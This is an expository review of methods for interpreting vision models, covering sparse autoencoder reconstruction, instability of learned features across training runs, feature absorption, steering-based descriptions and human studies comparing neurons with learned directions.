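Channel 25 may not be a mixture either. All its dataset examples are animals, so it could be a broad animal detector with many facets, visualised poorly. The visualisation of channel 1214 looks more like a failure of the optimiser, since at two time-steps it was noise that changed with the seed.

A simple test would be to stop the optimisation when channel 25 reaches 4 or 5. If the picture becomes one coherent animal, the fragments came from optimising too far. If it still shows feathers beside paws, the researcher could check which SAE features are active in each part of the picture. That would help distinguish a mixture from a single animal feature, if the SAE is reliable.

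### What the reconstruction leaves out

An SAE never rebuilds the activations perfectly, and whatever it leaves out is missing from its list of features. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) compares this leftover error for image and text encoders, using dictionaries of 8,192 entries. With 32 entries active, the residual is 0.34 for the image side of SigLIP2-base, a model that matches pictures with text, and 0.21 for the text side. For DINOv2-base it is 0.39, falling to 0.30 with 128 entries active. The paper treats these errors as small, but they suggest that image activations are harder to rebuild than text activations with the same number of active entries.

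A low overall error can also be misleading. If 97 per cent of a layer's variance lies along one direction, an SAE that reconstructs this direction perfectly but loses a third of the remaining variance still explains 99 per cent of the total. In an extreme case, Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the language model Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but left 33 per cent of the variance outside the main direction unexplained. A few unusually large activations cause this. Vision transformers also have large activations, in background patches, so it would be sensible to report the error outside the main direction for image models too.

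Researchers can check whether an SAE loses important information by testing whether the network still works with the SAE's reconstructions. *Line of Sight* (2025) reports such a test on a model that answers questions about pictures. When the researchers replaced the activations for every image patch with SAE reconstructions, accuracy fell only slightly on three benchmarks, which the paper takes as a sign that the SAEs capture visual features well. The result shows that the lost information mattered little for those questions, but not that the SAEs' entries are readable. In the DUNE comparison, the most faithful autoencoder was harder to interpret than the original neurons.

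The result also depends on the image model. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) describes linear classifiers trained on SAE features and tested on images unlike the SAE's training data. The classifiers did well with DINOv2 across a range of SAE settings, but with CLIP they did worse when the features were very sparse. The same study found that a trained ResNet's features are so specific to ImageNet that reconstructing them is trivial. A low reconstruction error on an ImageNet classifier's features may therefore be weak evidence that the SAE is good.

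### Different dictionaries from different training runs

If an SAE recovered the features a network uses, retraining it from a different random start should give the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this on language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They paired the features of two SAEs to maximize total similarity, and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder directions. In Pythia 160M, 42 per cent of 32,768 features were shared. In Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000, 30 per cent were. Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35 per cent of one SAE's features appeared in none of the others. Many of these unmatched features had good explanations, so another run won't necessarily find a feature that is easy to interpret.

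SAEs trained on image models also vary between training runs. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, trained TopK SAEs on DINOv2 four times, changing only the random seed, and found an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 between the best-matched directions. They suggest as a first approximation that half the concepts survive and the other half are new. However, we can't infer how many survive from the average alone, because it would also be 0.5 if every direction had turned by 60 degrees.

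Their remedy is to require every dictionary direction to be a weighted average of real activation vectors or, in a relaxed version, close to one. This made the dictionaries about as stable as those of older methods such as NMF, and the relaxed version reconstructed the activations as accurately as ordinary SAEs did. But a stable direction can still mix features. As with the atlas cells, an average of sand patches and water patches is a mixture, and a method could return the same mixture every time.

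Part of the instability arises because TopK runs can settle on different dictionaries that reconstruct the activations equally well. A penalty on total activation strength favours some of these dictionaries over others. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between runs for ReLU SAEs with that penalty than for TopK SAEs. When Delisle and Tan added a penalty of this kind to TopK SAEs on GPT-2, the share of the 50 most important features that reappeared in another run rose from 6 to 95 per cent, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction.

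In these models, the instability at the top of the ranking came from the dominant direction, which one feature or endless combinations of several can rebuild. Removing that direction before training and adding it back afterwards made the top 50 far more consistent. But only 44 to 68 per cent of features across the whole dictionary reappeared, so the fix doesn't remove the general instability.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, argue that the remaining instability is less damaging than it sounds. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. Many features appeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group appeared in almost none. Removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones still did less harm to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. The unstable features pointed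 in different directions from run to run but together covered much the same region of activation space.

This seems to contradict Delisle and Tan, who found that the most important features were the least reproducible. But they looked at the top 50, while Gerasimov and colleagues sampled from all the stable and unstable features. Over the whole dictionary, Delisle and Tan also found a weak positive link between importance and reproducibility. For a researcher who wants to name a single feature, shared axes matter more than a shared plane. The 96-run test would be worth repeating on an image model.

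### Features that split and features with holes

The size of the dictionary also affects what counts as a feature. A larger SAE often has several specific features in place of one broad one. A feature for balls might become one for golf balls and one for footballs, and it's hard to say which dictionary is right. The same question applies to Gorton's general boundary feature and fur-specific boundary feature.

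The sparsity penalty encourages a dictionary to store combinations of features as single entries. Suppose a patch is both black-and-white and a mosaic, at strength 5 each, and the two directions are at right angles. Using two entries gives a penalty of 10, while using a single entry for black-and-white mosaics, with a direction halfway between the two, gives $5\sqrt2$, or about 7.1. A large dictionary with spare entries can therefore lower its loss by storing the combination, even if the network represents the two parts separately. The penalty can merge features that often occur together, even though it separates those that rarely do, such as cats and cars.

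Splitting can still help with mixed units, but Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove a limit for ReLU SAEs in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. Each entry is active on one side of a flat boundary, so the region where every entry in a group is active has no dents or holes. If other dogs lie between terriers in activation space, no such group can select every terrier without including some of those dogs, and adding entries doesn't change this. The researchers expect this difficulty especially when one concept is part of a broader one.

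Broad features can also develop exceptions, which researchers call absorption. Paulo and Belrose describe an example from language models, where a feature for words starting with L may not activate on "lion" because a separate "lion" feature already represents the first letter. Similarly, an SAE on an image model could have a dog feature that doesn't activate on dalmatians. As with the mosaic, one dalmatian entry that includes "dog" incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than a dog entry plus a spots entry.

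Absorption is hard to notice from pictures. The optimised image and top photographs for the dog feature would all show dogs, so they wouldn't reveal that the feature misses dalmatians. Someone who switched off the feature to stop a network recognising dogs would find that the network still recognised dalmatians, and might wrongly conclude that it does so without using "dog" at all.

It isn't clear how common absorption is in image models. Paulo and Belrose found none in their own SAEs, though they note that the available measure may not suit the layers they used. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) points out that reconstruction error can be used for images as it is for text, but tests of what a feature means have to be adapted to visual concepts. The dictionary may also lack the particular concept a researcher needs, a more basic problem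 that Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) raise in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* for work that tries to remove unwanted concepts.

### Adding a feature to a blank image

With thousands of entries in a dictionary, optimising and inspecting a picture for each is slow. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, get a description in words instead. They use models that combine a vision encoder with a language model, and give the encoder a plain white image. In one of its layers, they add the direction of an SAE feature at every position:

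$$h_{x,y}\leftarrow h_{x,y}+\alpha\,d_i,$$

where $\alpha$ sets how strongly they add it. Then they ask the language model what it sees. If it describes branches, the feature probably stands for branches, since the image contains nothing else.

Optimised pictures show what activates a feature, whereas steering shows how the feature affects the rest of the network. The two can differ because an SAE uses one set of weights to detect a feature and another to write it back into the activations. Steering needs no image optimisation, so it avoids speckle and most regularisation choices. But $\alpha$ can push the activations outside their normal range, and a language model may give a fluent description of a meaningless direction. To check for this, the researchers also steered with random directions and with shuffled features, and the resulting descriptions scored much worse.

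They compared steering with the usual method, which shows the language model the five images that activate a feature most strongly. One test generated new pictures from each description and measured how often they activated the feature more than a random photograph did. Chance would give 50 per cent. On Gemma 3's vision encoder, steering reached 67.5 per cent, and the top-image method reached 79.1 per cent when the images had heatmaps marking where the feature was active. Adding the feature's direction while the model processed those same images raised this to 83.8 per cent.

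Steering alone is therefore weaker, but it makes different mistakes. For one feature, the top images gave the description "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while steering gave a description of thin, intertwining branches with berries. Birds often sit on branches, so the photographs contain both, but the blank image used for steering has no bird in it. The researchers found more such cases among the 300 features on which the two methods' scores differed most. They chose these features for that disagreement, so the cases don't show how often top images mislead in general.

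Agreement between the methods is also useful, because when steering and the top images led to similar descriptions, the top-image description usually scored better in the tests with generated pictures. Ferrando and colleagues didn't compare steering with optimised pictures. Szokalski and Modrzejewski made that comparison for their image generator, where steering with feature 9984 gave grey-beige images without the diagonal. That network had no language model to describe the feature, so the researchers had to interpret a generated picture themselves.

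## Whether people find separated features easier to read than channels

Much of the evidence that separated features are clearer than channels comes from researchers looking at their own pictures, or from small surveys. Eight people checked O'Mahony and colleagues' concept vectors, and 22 people compared sequences of patches for Dey and colleagues. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments with 481 people, comparing single neurons with directions learned by NMF in two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. In every experiment people did better with the directions, and the advantage grew in deeper layers.

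### Pairing each neuron with a direction

The paper's first version, *Local vs distributed representations* (2024), describes how the researchers set up the comparison in ResNet50. They took 80 neurons (mostly whole channels, in the terms used so far) from 43 layers, and found a partner for each one:

1. Find the 300 photographs that activate the neuron most.
2. Use NMF to learn ten directions from the layer's activations on those photographs.
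3. Pick the direction that is most often the strongest of the ten.
4. Rank photographs by their activation along that direction.

The third step needs a rule for choosing a direction because the other directions may contain only noise. A random choice would bias the comparison against NMF, and choosing the direction that matters most to the classifier would bias it against the neurons, which weren't selected for importance.

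The rule still limits what the experiment can show. Suppose a neuron's 300 photographs consist of 200 cats and 100 cars, and NMF finds a direction for each. The rule selects the cat direction, so participants never see the car direction. They will find the cat direction easier to recognise than the neuron. But this compares the neuron only with its most common feature, and we don't learn whether people could read the others.

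### Choosing between two photographs

On each trial, a participant saw nine photographs on the right of the screen that strongly activate the unit, and nine on the left that barely activate it. Two new photographs appeared between them, and the participant had to pick the one that belonged with those on the right. Guessing would be correct half the time. Each person did 40 trials, either all with neurons or all with directions.

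People do fairly well with neurons. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), an earlier study with the same task, found an accuracy of about 83 per cent for ResNet50, and Colin and colleagues got a similar result for their neurons. Directions can therefore improve on neurons by at most about 17 percentage points.

People can get some trials right without understanding what the unit detects. If the photographs on the left all show monkeys and one of the two new photographs does too, the other must be correct. The second experiment therefore used weakly activating photographs from the same classes as the strongly activating ones, or from related classes when there weren't enough. Accuracy for neurons in the last block of layers dropped sharply. The overall gap between neurons and directions was also wider than before, but the change wasn't statistically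 significant. The third experiment added optimised images to the photographs, and people were again more accurate with directions than with neurons.

The effect of depth fits Fel and colleagues' argument that concepts become more blended toward a classifier's final layer. If neurons in early layers are mostly unmixed, NMF has little to separate there.

In the first version of the paper, Colin and colleagues tested only ResNet50. They recruited 560 people and analysed the answers of the 393 who passed their checks. When they added VGG16 in the revision, they found that ResNet50 is the more interpretable of the two networks, but that this shows up only when people look at directions. ResNet50's directions line up less closely with single neurons, so a test of neurons underrates it. Colin and colleagues say that this poorer alignment is consistent with more superposition. Their caution is appropriate,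 because a rotation of the features could also produce it.

In the first version, the researchers also tested whether the classifier relies on these directions. They set a neuron or a direction to zero on its 300 top photographs and measured how far the class score fell. Removing directions lowered the score more than removing neurons in all but one group of layers. However, a direction can involve many channels and a neuron involves only one, so removing a direction may simply take away more of the activation.

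### Getting the answer by elimination

Choosing photographs from similar classes didn't fully solve the monkey problem. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how well people can do by elimination alone. They repeated the task with neurons from two networks, but replaced the nine strongly activating photographs with ones from the middle of the ranking, around number 25,000 out of 50,000. Those photographs contain almost no information about the neuron, so people should have had to guess. They were right 60.0 per cent of the time for ResNet50 and 53.6 per cent for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32.

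Subtracting each model's baseline reverses an earlier ranking. ResNet50 had beaten the transformer by 83 per cent to 80, but it is only about 23 points above its baseline, while the transformer is about 27 above its own. The same correction could change the gap between neurons and NMF directions. If the photographs that barely activate a direction are easier to recognise as a group than those that barely activate a neuron, elimination will help more with directions. The control experiment tested only neurons, so we don't know whether this is so.

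### A score that needs no participants

In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) automated the judgement of interpretability. Their interpretability index is the average similarity between every pair of the five images that most activate a direction. They mainly measured similarity with LPIPS, which compares the activations that two images produce in a separate, already trained network.

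They checked LPIPS against the human answers from *Scale Alone*. In each trial, a simple program picked whichever new photograph was closest, by LPIPS, to any of the nine strongly activating ones. For the early layers of ResNet50, its agreement with people's choices reached an AUC of 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was poorer in later layers. The check also didn't directly test the index, which is a different calculation based on the same similarities.

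The main test used an early layer, with 256 neurons, of a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. The researchers averaged each channel's activations over the image, clustered the resulting vectors with k-means, and used the clusters as directions. These directions scored higher than the neurons, and the number of clusters (128, 256 or 512) made no difference. They also scored higher than principal components, NMF and a small sparse autoencoder. The mean index was −0.0159 for k-means and −0.0188 for the best autoencoder. Higher is better, but the units are arbitrary, so it's hard to say whether the gap is large.

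K-means groups images with similar activations, so a score based on how similar the top images are suits it particularly well, as it did in Bağcı and colleagues' comparison.

Klindt and colleagues repeated the analysis on untrained networks, and clusters scored higher than neurons there too. An untrained network hasn't learned any features, so at least some of the advantage must come from the images and the clustering. To tell how much training contributes, we would need to know how much larger the advantage is in the trained network.

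They also added the activations of every pair of neurons in a layer, after putting them on a common scale, and compared the sum's index with that of the better neuron. Most sums scored lower, as expected if adding channels usually mixes features. A good fraction scored higher, though, including some pairs whose activations were uncorrelated. The neurons with the lowest scores had the most room to improve. But 256 neurons make 32,640 pairs, and because the index is based on only five images, some pairs will score highly by luck. The best pairs are worth checking on new images.

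### Coherent at the top, mixed lower down

Klindt and colleagues' index uses five images, and Colin and colleagues drew a neuron's nine examples from its top 150. As with the wheel and the pillow, a direction can do perfectly on both and still be mixed lower down. An invented direction, measured on 50,000 photographs, shows how much the top images can miss:

| Photographs | Number | Average reading | Total reading |
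|---|---|---|---|
| dog faces, strong response | 200 | 9 | 1,800 |
| dog faces, weak response | 300 | 5 | 1,500 |
| car fronts | 700 | 5 | 3,500 |
| everything else | 48,800 | 0 | 0 |

The 150 photographs that activate the direction most all show dog faces. Participants would pick the right photograph nearly every time and would agree that the direction detects dogs. But 700 of the 1,200 photographs that activate it show cars, and these account for just over half of the total activation.

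These tasks measure whether a set of images has something visible in common. *Local vs distributed representations* calls the task a loose proxy for interpretability and warns that people can group images correctly without understanding why they belong together. The revised paper defines interpretability as visual coherence for the experiment, which is clear enough if readers take the word to mean only that.

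Klindt and colleagues made their automated task harder by using images with weaker activations, nearer the middle of the range. Accuracy fell for both neurons and clusters but remained higher for clusters. The difference was largest when the program matched images by average colour and smallest when it matched them by class, so much of what the clusters capture at this early layer may be colour. Sampling from the middle of the range wouldn't work for the dog and car direction, because its activation is zero for nearly every photograph. A researcher would have to sample from the 1,200 photographs that activate it.

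Even a direction that responds to dogs at every level might have no effect on the network's decisions if later layers give it no weight. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes this point about sparse autoencoders, and notes that researchers studying vision models have begun to call for controlled interventions alongside top images.

### Does the network treat an optimised image like a photograph?

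Another problem with optimised images is that the network may process them differently from photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested this on GoogLeNet. They used the units in its last layer because each stands for one class, so it is clear what each should detect. If the image optimised for "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units in earlier layers as a photograph of a cat does.

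They measured similarity with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of two lists of activations from strongest to weakest. In each layer they calculated three averages: $s_{\text{same}}$ for two photographs of the same class, $s_{\text{diff}}$ for two photographs of different classes, and $s_{\text{vis}}$ for a photograph and the optimised image for its class. They then rescaled the last one:

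$$\frac{s_{\text{vis}}-s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}}-s_{\text{diff}}}.$$

The score is 1 if the optimised cat resembles a photograph of a cat as closely as another cat photograph does, and 0 if it resembles one no more closely than a photograph of a pizza does. For example, if the correlation with a cat photograph were 0.30 for another cat photograph, 0.10 for a pizza photograph and 0.12 for the optimised cat, the score would be (0.12 − 0.10)/(0.30 − 0.10), or 0.1.

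The scores were close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of GoogLeNet's layers and rose only in the last third. Cosine similarity and ordinary correlation showed the same pattern. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation doesn't explain how networks process natural images.

That conclusion seems a little too strong. Photographs of one class share things that don't help to identify it, such as the lawns behind dogs, and these raise $s_{\text{same}}$. An optimised image is supposed to leave them out, so even a perfect one might score below 1. Differences in early layers are also unsurprising, as Geirhos and colleagues accept, because optimised images have strange colours and textures. Scores near 0 in the middle layers, where the network is supposed to be detecting parts of objects, are harder to explain away. The experiment doesn't cover hidden channels such as channel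 55, but the optimised images for those channels come from the same kind of procedure.

Geirhos and colleagues also show that someone with access to a network can make its visualisations misleading without noticeably changing how it classifies photographs.

The theoretical argument by Geirhos and colleagues is close to the dog and car example. Suppose a unit's activation runs from 0 to 10, and we know exactly which images produce the 0 and the 10. For any other image, we could guess 5 and never be wrong by more than 5. They prove that no method of reading the two extreme images can guarantee anything better, even if we know that the unit belongs to a trained neural network, because for every such function, another has the same extremes but behaves quite differently in between. This result concerns the worst case, so optimised images may still be informative in most cases, but a researcher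 has to test the unit on other inputs to check.

They recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses and other methods to confirm them. They also ask anyone who proposes a new visualisation method to run the similarity check. *VITAL* uses an approach they suggest, matching the activations of real images instead of maximising activation. We should therefore expect its images to score better, but the score would be weaker evidence because the method optimises something close to what the check measures.

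Clean pictures are therefore a poor way to choose between methods of separating features. A method that drops a neuron's rarer meanings will produce cleaner pictures than one that keeps them, and stronger regularisation can make a picture cleaner without changing the direction. Clean pictures do give a researcher something definite to test. If the picture for a direction shows only dogs, it implies that cars don't activate that direction, and a few hundred photographs of cars are enough to check this.

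### Where a feature fires and what makes it fire

In vision transformers, even the location where a feature is active can mislead readers about what activated it. A transformer mixes information between patches across the whole image, so a patch can activate a feature because of something elsewhere. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a CLIP feature they call "despair". In one picture it was strongest on a patch of background floor, but when they traced the activation back to the pixels, they found that it came from spilled pills elsewhere.

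They checked such traces by pasting patches of the original image onto a blank one, starting with the supposedly most important patches. The feature's activation recovered faster when they ordered the patches by traced contribution than by how strong the feature was at each patch. They also inspected 100 features in each layer by hand. Mismatches were rare before layer 9 and reached about 14 per cent in layer 22. People shown only the strongest patches for mismatched features might agree on a label but be wrong about what activated the feature.

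### Asking people and programs to predict

A stricter test is to ask someone who has seen a feature's pictures to predict how it will respond to a new image. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* replaced the choice between two photographs with two other tasks. Participants saw an optimised image for a feature, nine photographs that activate it, and heatmaps showing where it responds. Some then clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to respond. Others wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence.

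A click scores 50 if it lands on a pixel with the photograph's average activation and 100 if it lands on the peak. If 70 per cent of the pixels are below the average and someone clicks on a pixel with a higher activation than 85 per cent of all the pixels, the click scores 75, because 85 is halfway between 70 and 100. The researchers scored descriptions by how well they matched the photographs, as measured by CLIP, and by how closely different people's descriptions agreed.

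The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on six vision transformers. People's clicks scored 86 for ViT-B, which was trained with labels, and 71 for DINOv2, which was trained without them. But people were slightly more confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features than of any other model's. Many interpretability researchers treat DINOv2 as a reference, so this mismatch is a useful warning that features can seem clearer to people than they are.

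Features were easier to read in models where they responded to small, confined regions. The correlation with the click score was 0.91, though across only six models. *Scale Alone* looked for a similar pattern among single neurons and found no meaningful relation. Both findings can hold because the first compares averages for whole models and the second compares individual units.

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, gave the prediction task to a language model. One program captions each patch of a feature's top images. The language model reads the captions and activations for five images and proposes a concept, then uses it to predict the activations in ten others, five top images and five random ones. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. When the researchers shuffled the captions as a control, the score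 fell to about zero.

They calculated this score and several common ones for 27 combinations of autoencoder, image model and dataset. The prediction score didn't correlate strongly with any of the others, including a similarity score based on how alike the images that activate a feature are. The combination with the best similarity score, 0.106, scored only 0.16 for prediction, and the one with the best prediction score, 0.43, scored 0.001 for similarity. An autoencoder chosen by one score could therefore do badly on the other.

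It isn't certain which score to trust. Chiaburu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between their score and human predictions, but they used only 14 images and two features, and the confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87. Captions also lose visual detail, so a feature can score badly because the captions were poor. The test might still miss the cars in the dog and car example. Only 1.4 per cent of the photographs show cars that activate the direction, so five random photographs would include at least one about 7 per cent of the time.

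Photographs altered in one known way would be a more direct test. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* describes a set of bird pictures in which a single attribute has been swapped, but the set was designed for a different kind of model. Neither of the newer prediction studies compared autoencoder features with the original channels. The large-scale human evidence that separated features are easier to read than channels still comes from the task of choosing between two photographs, where ruling one out can help people choose correctly.
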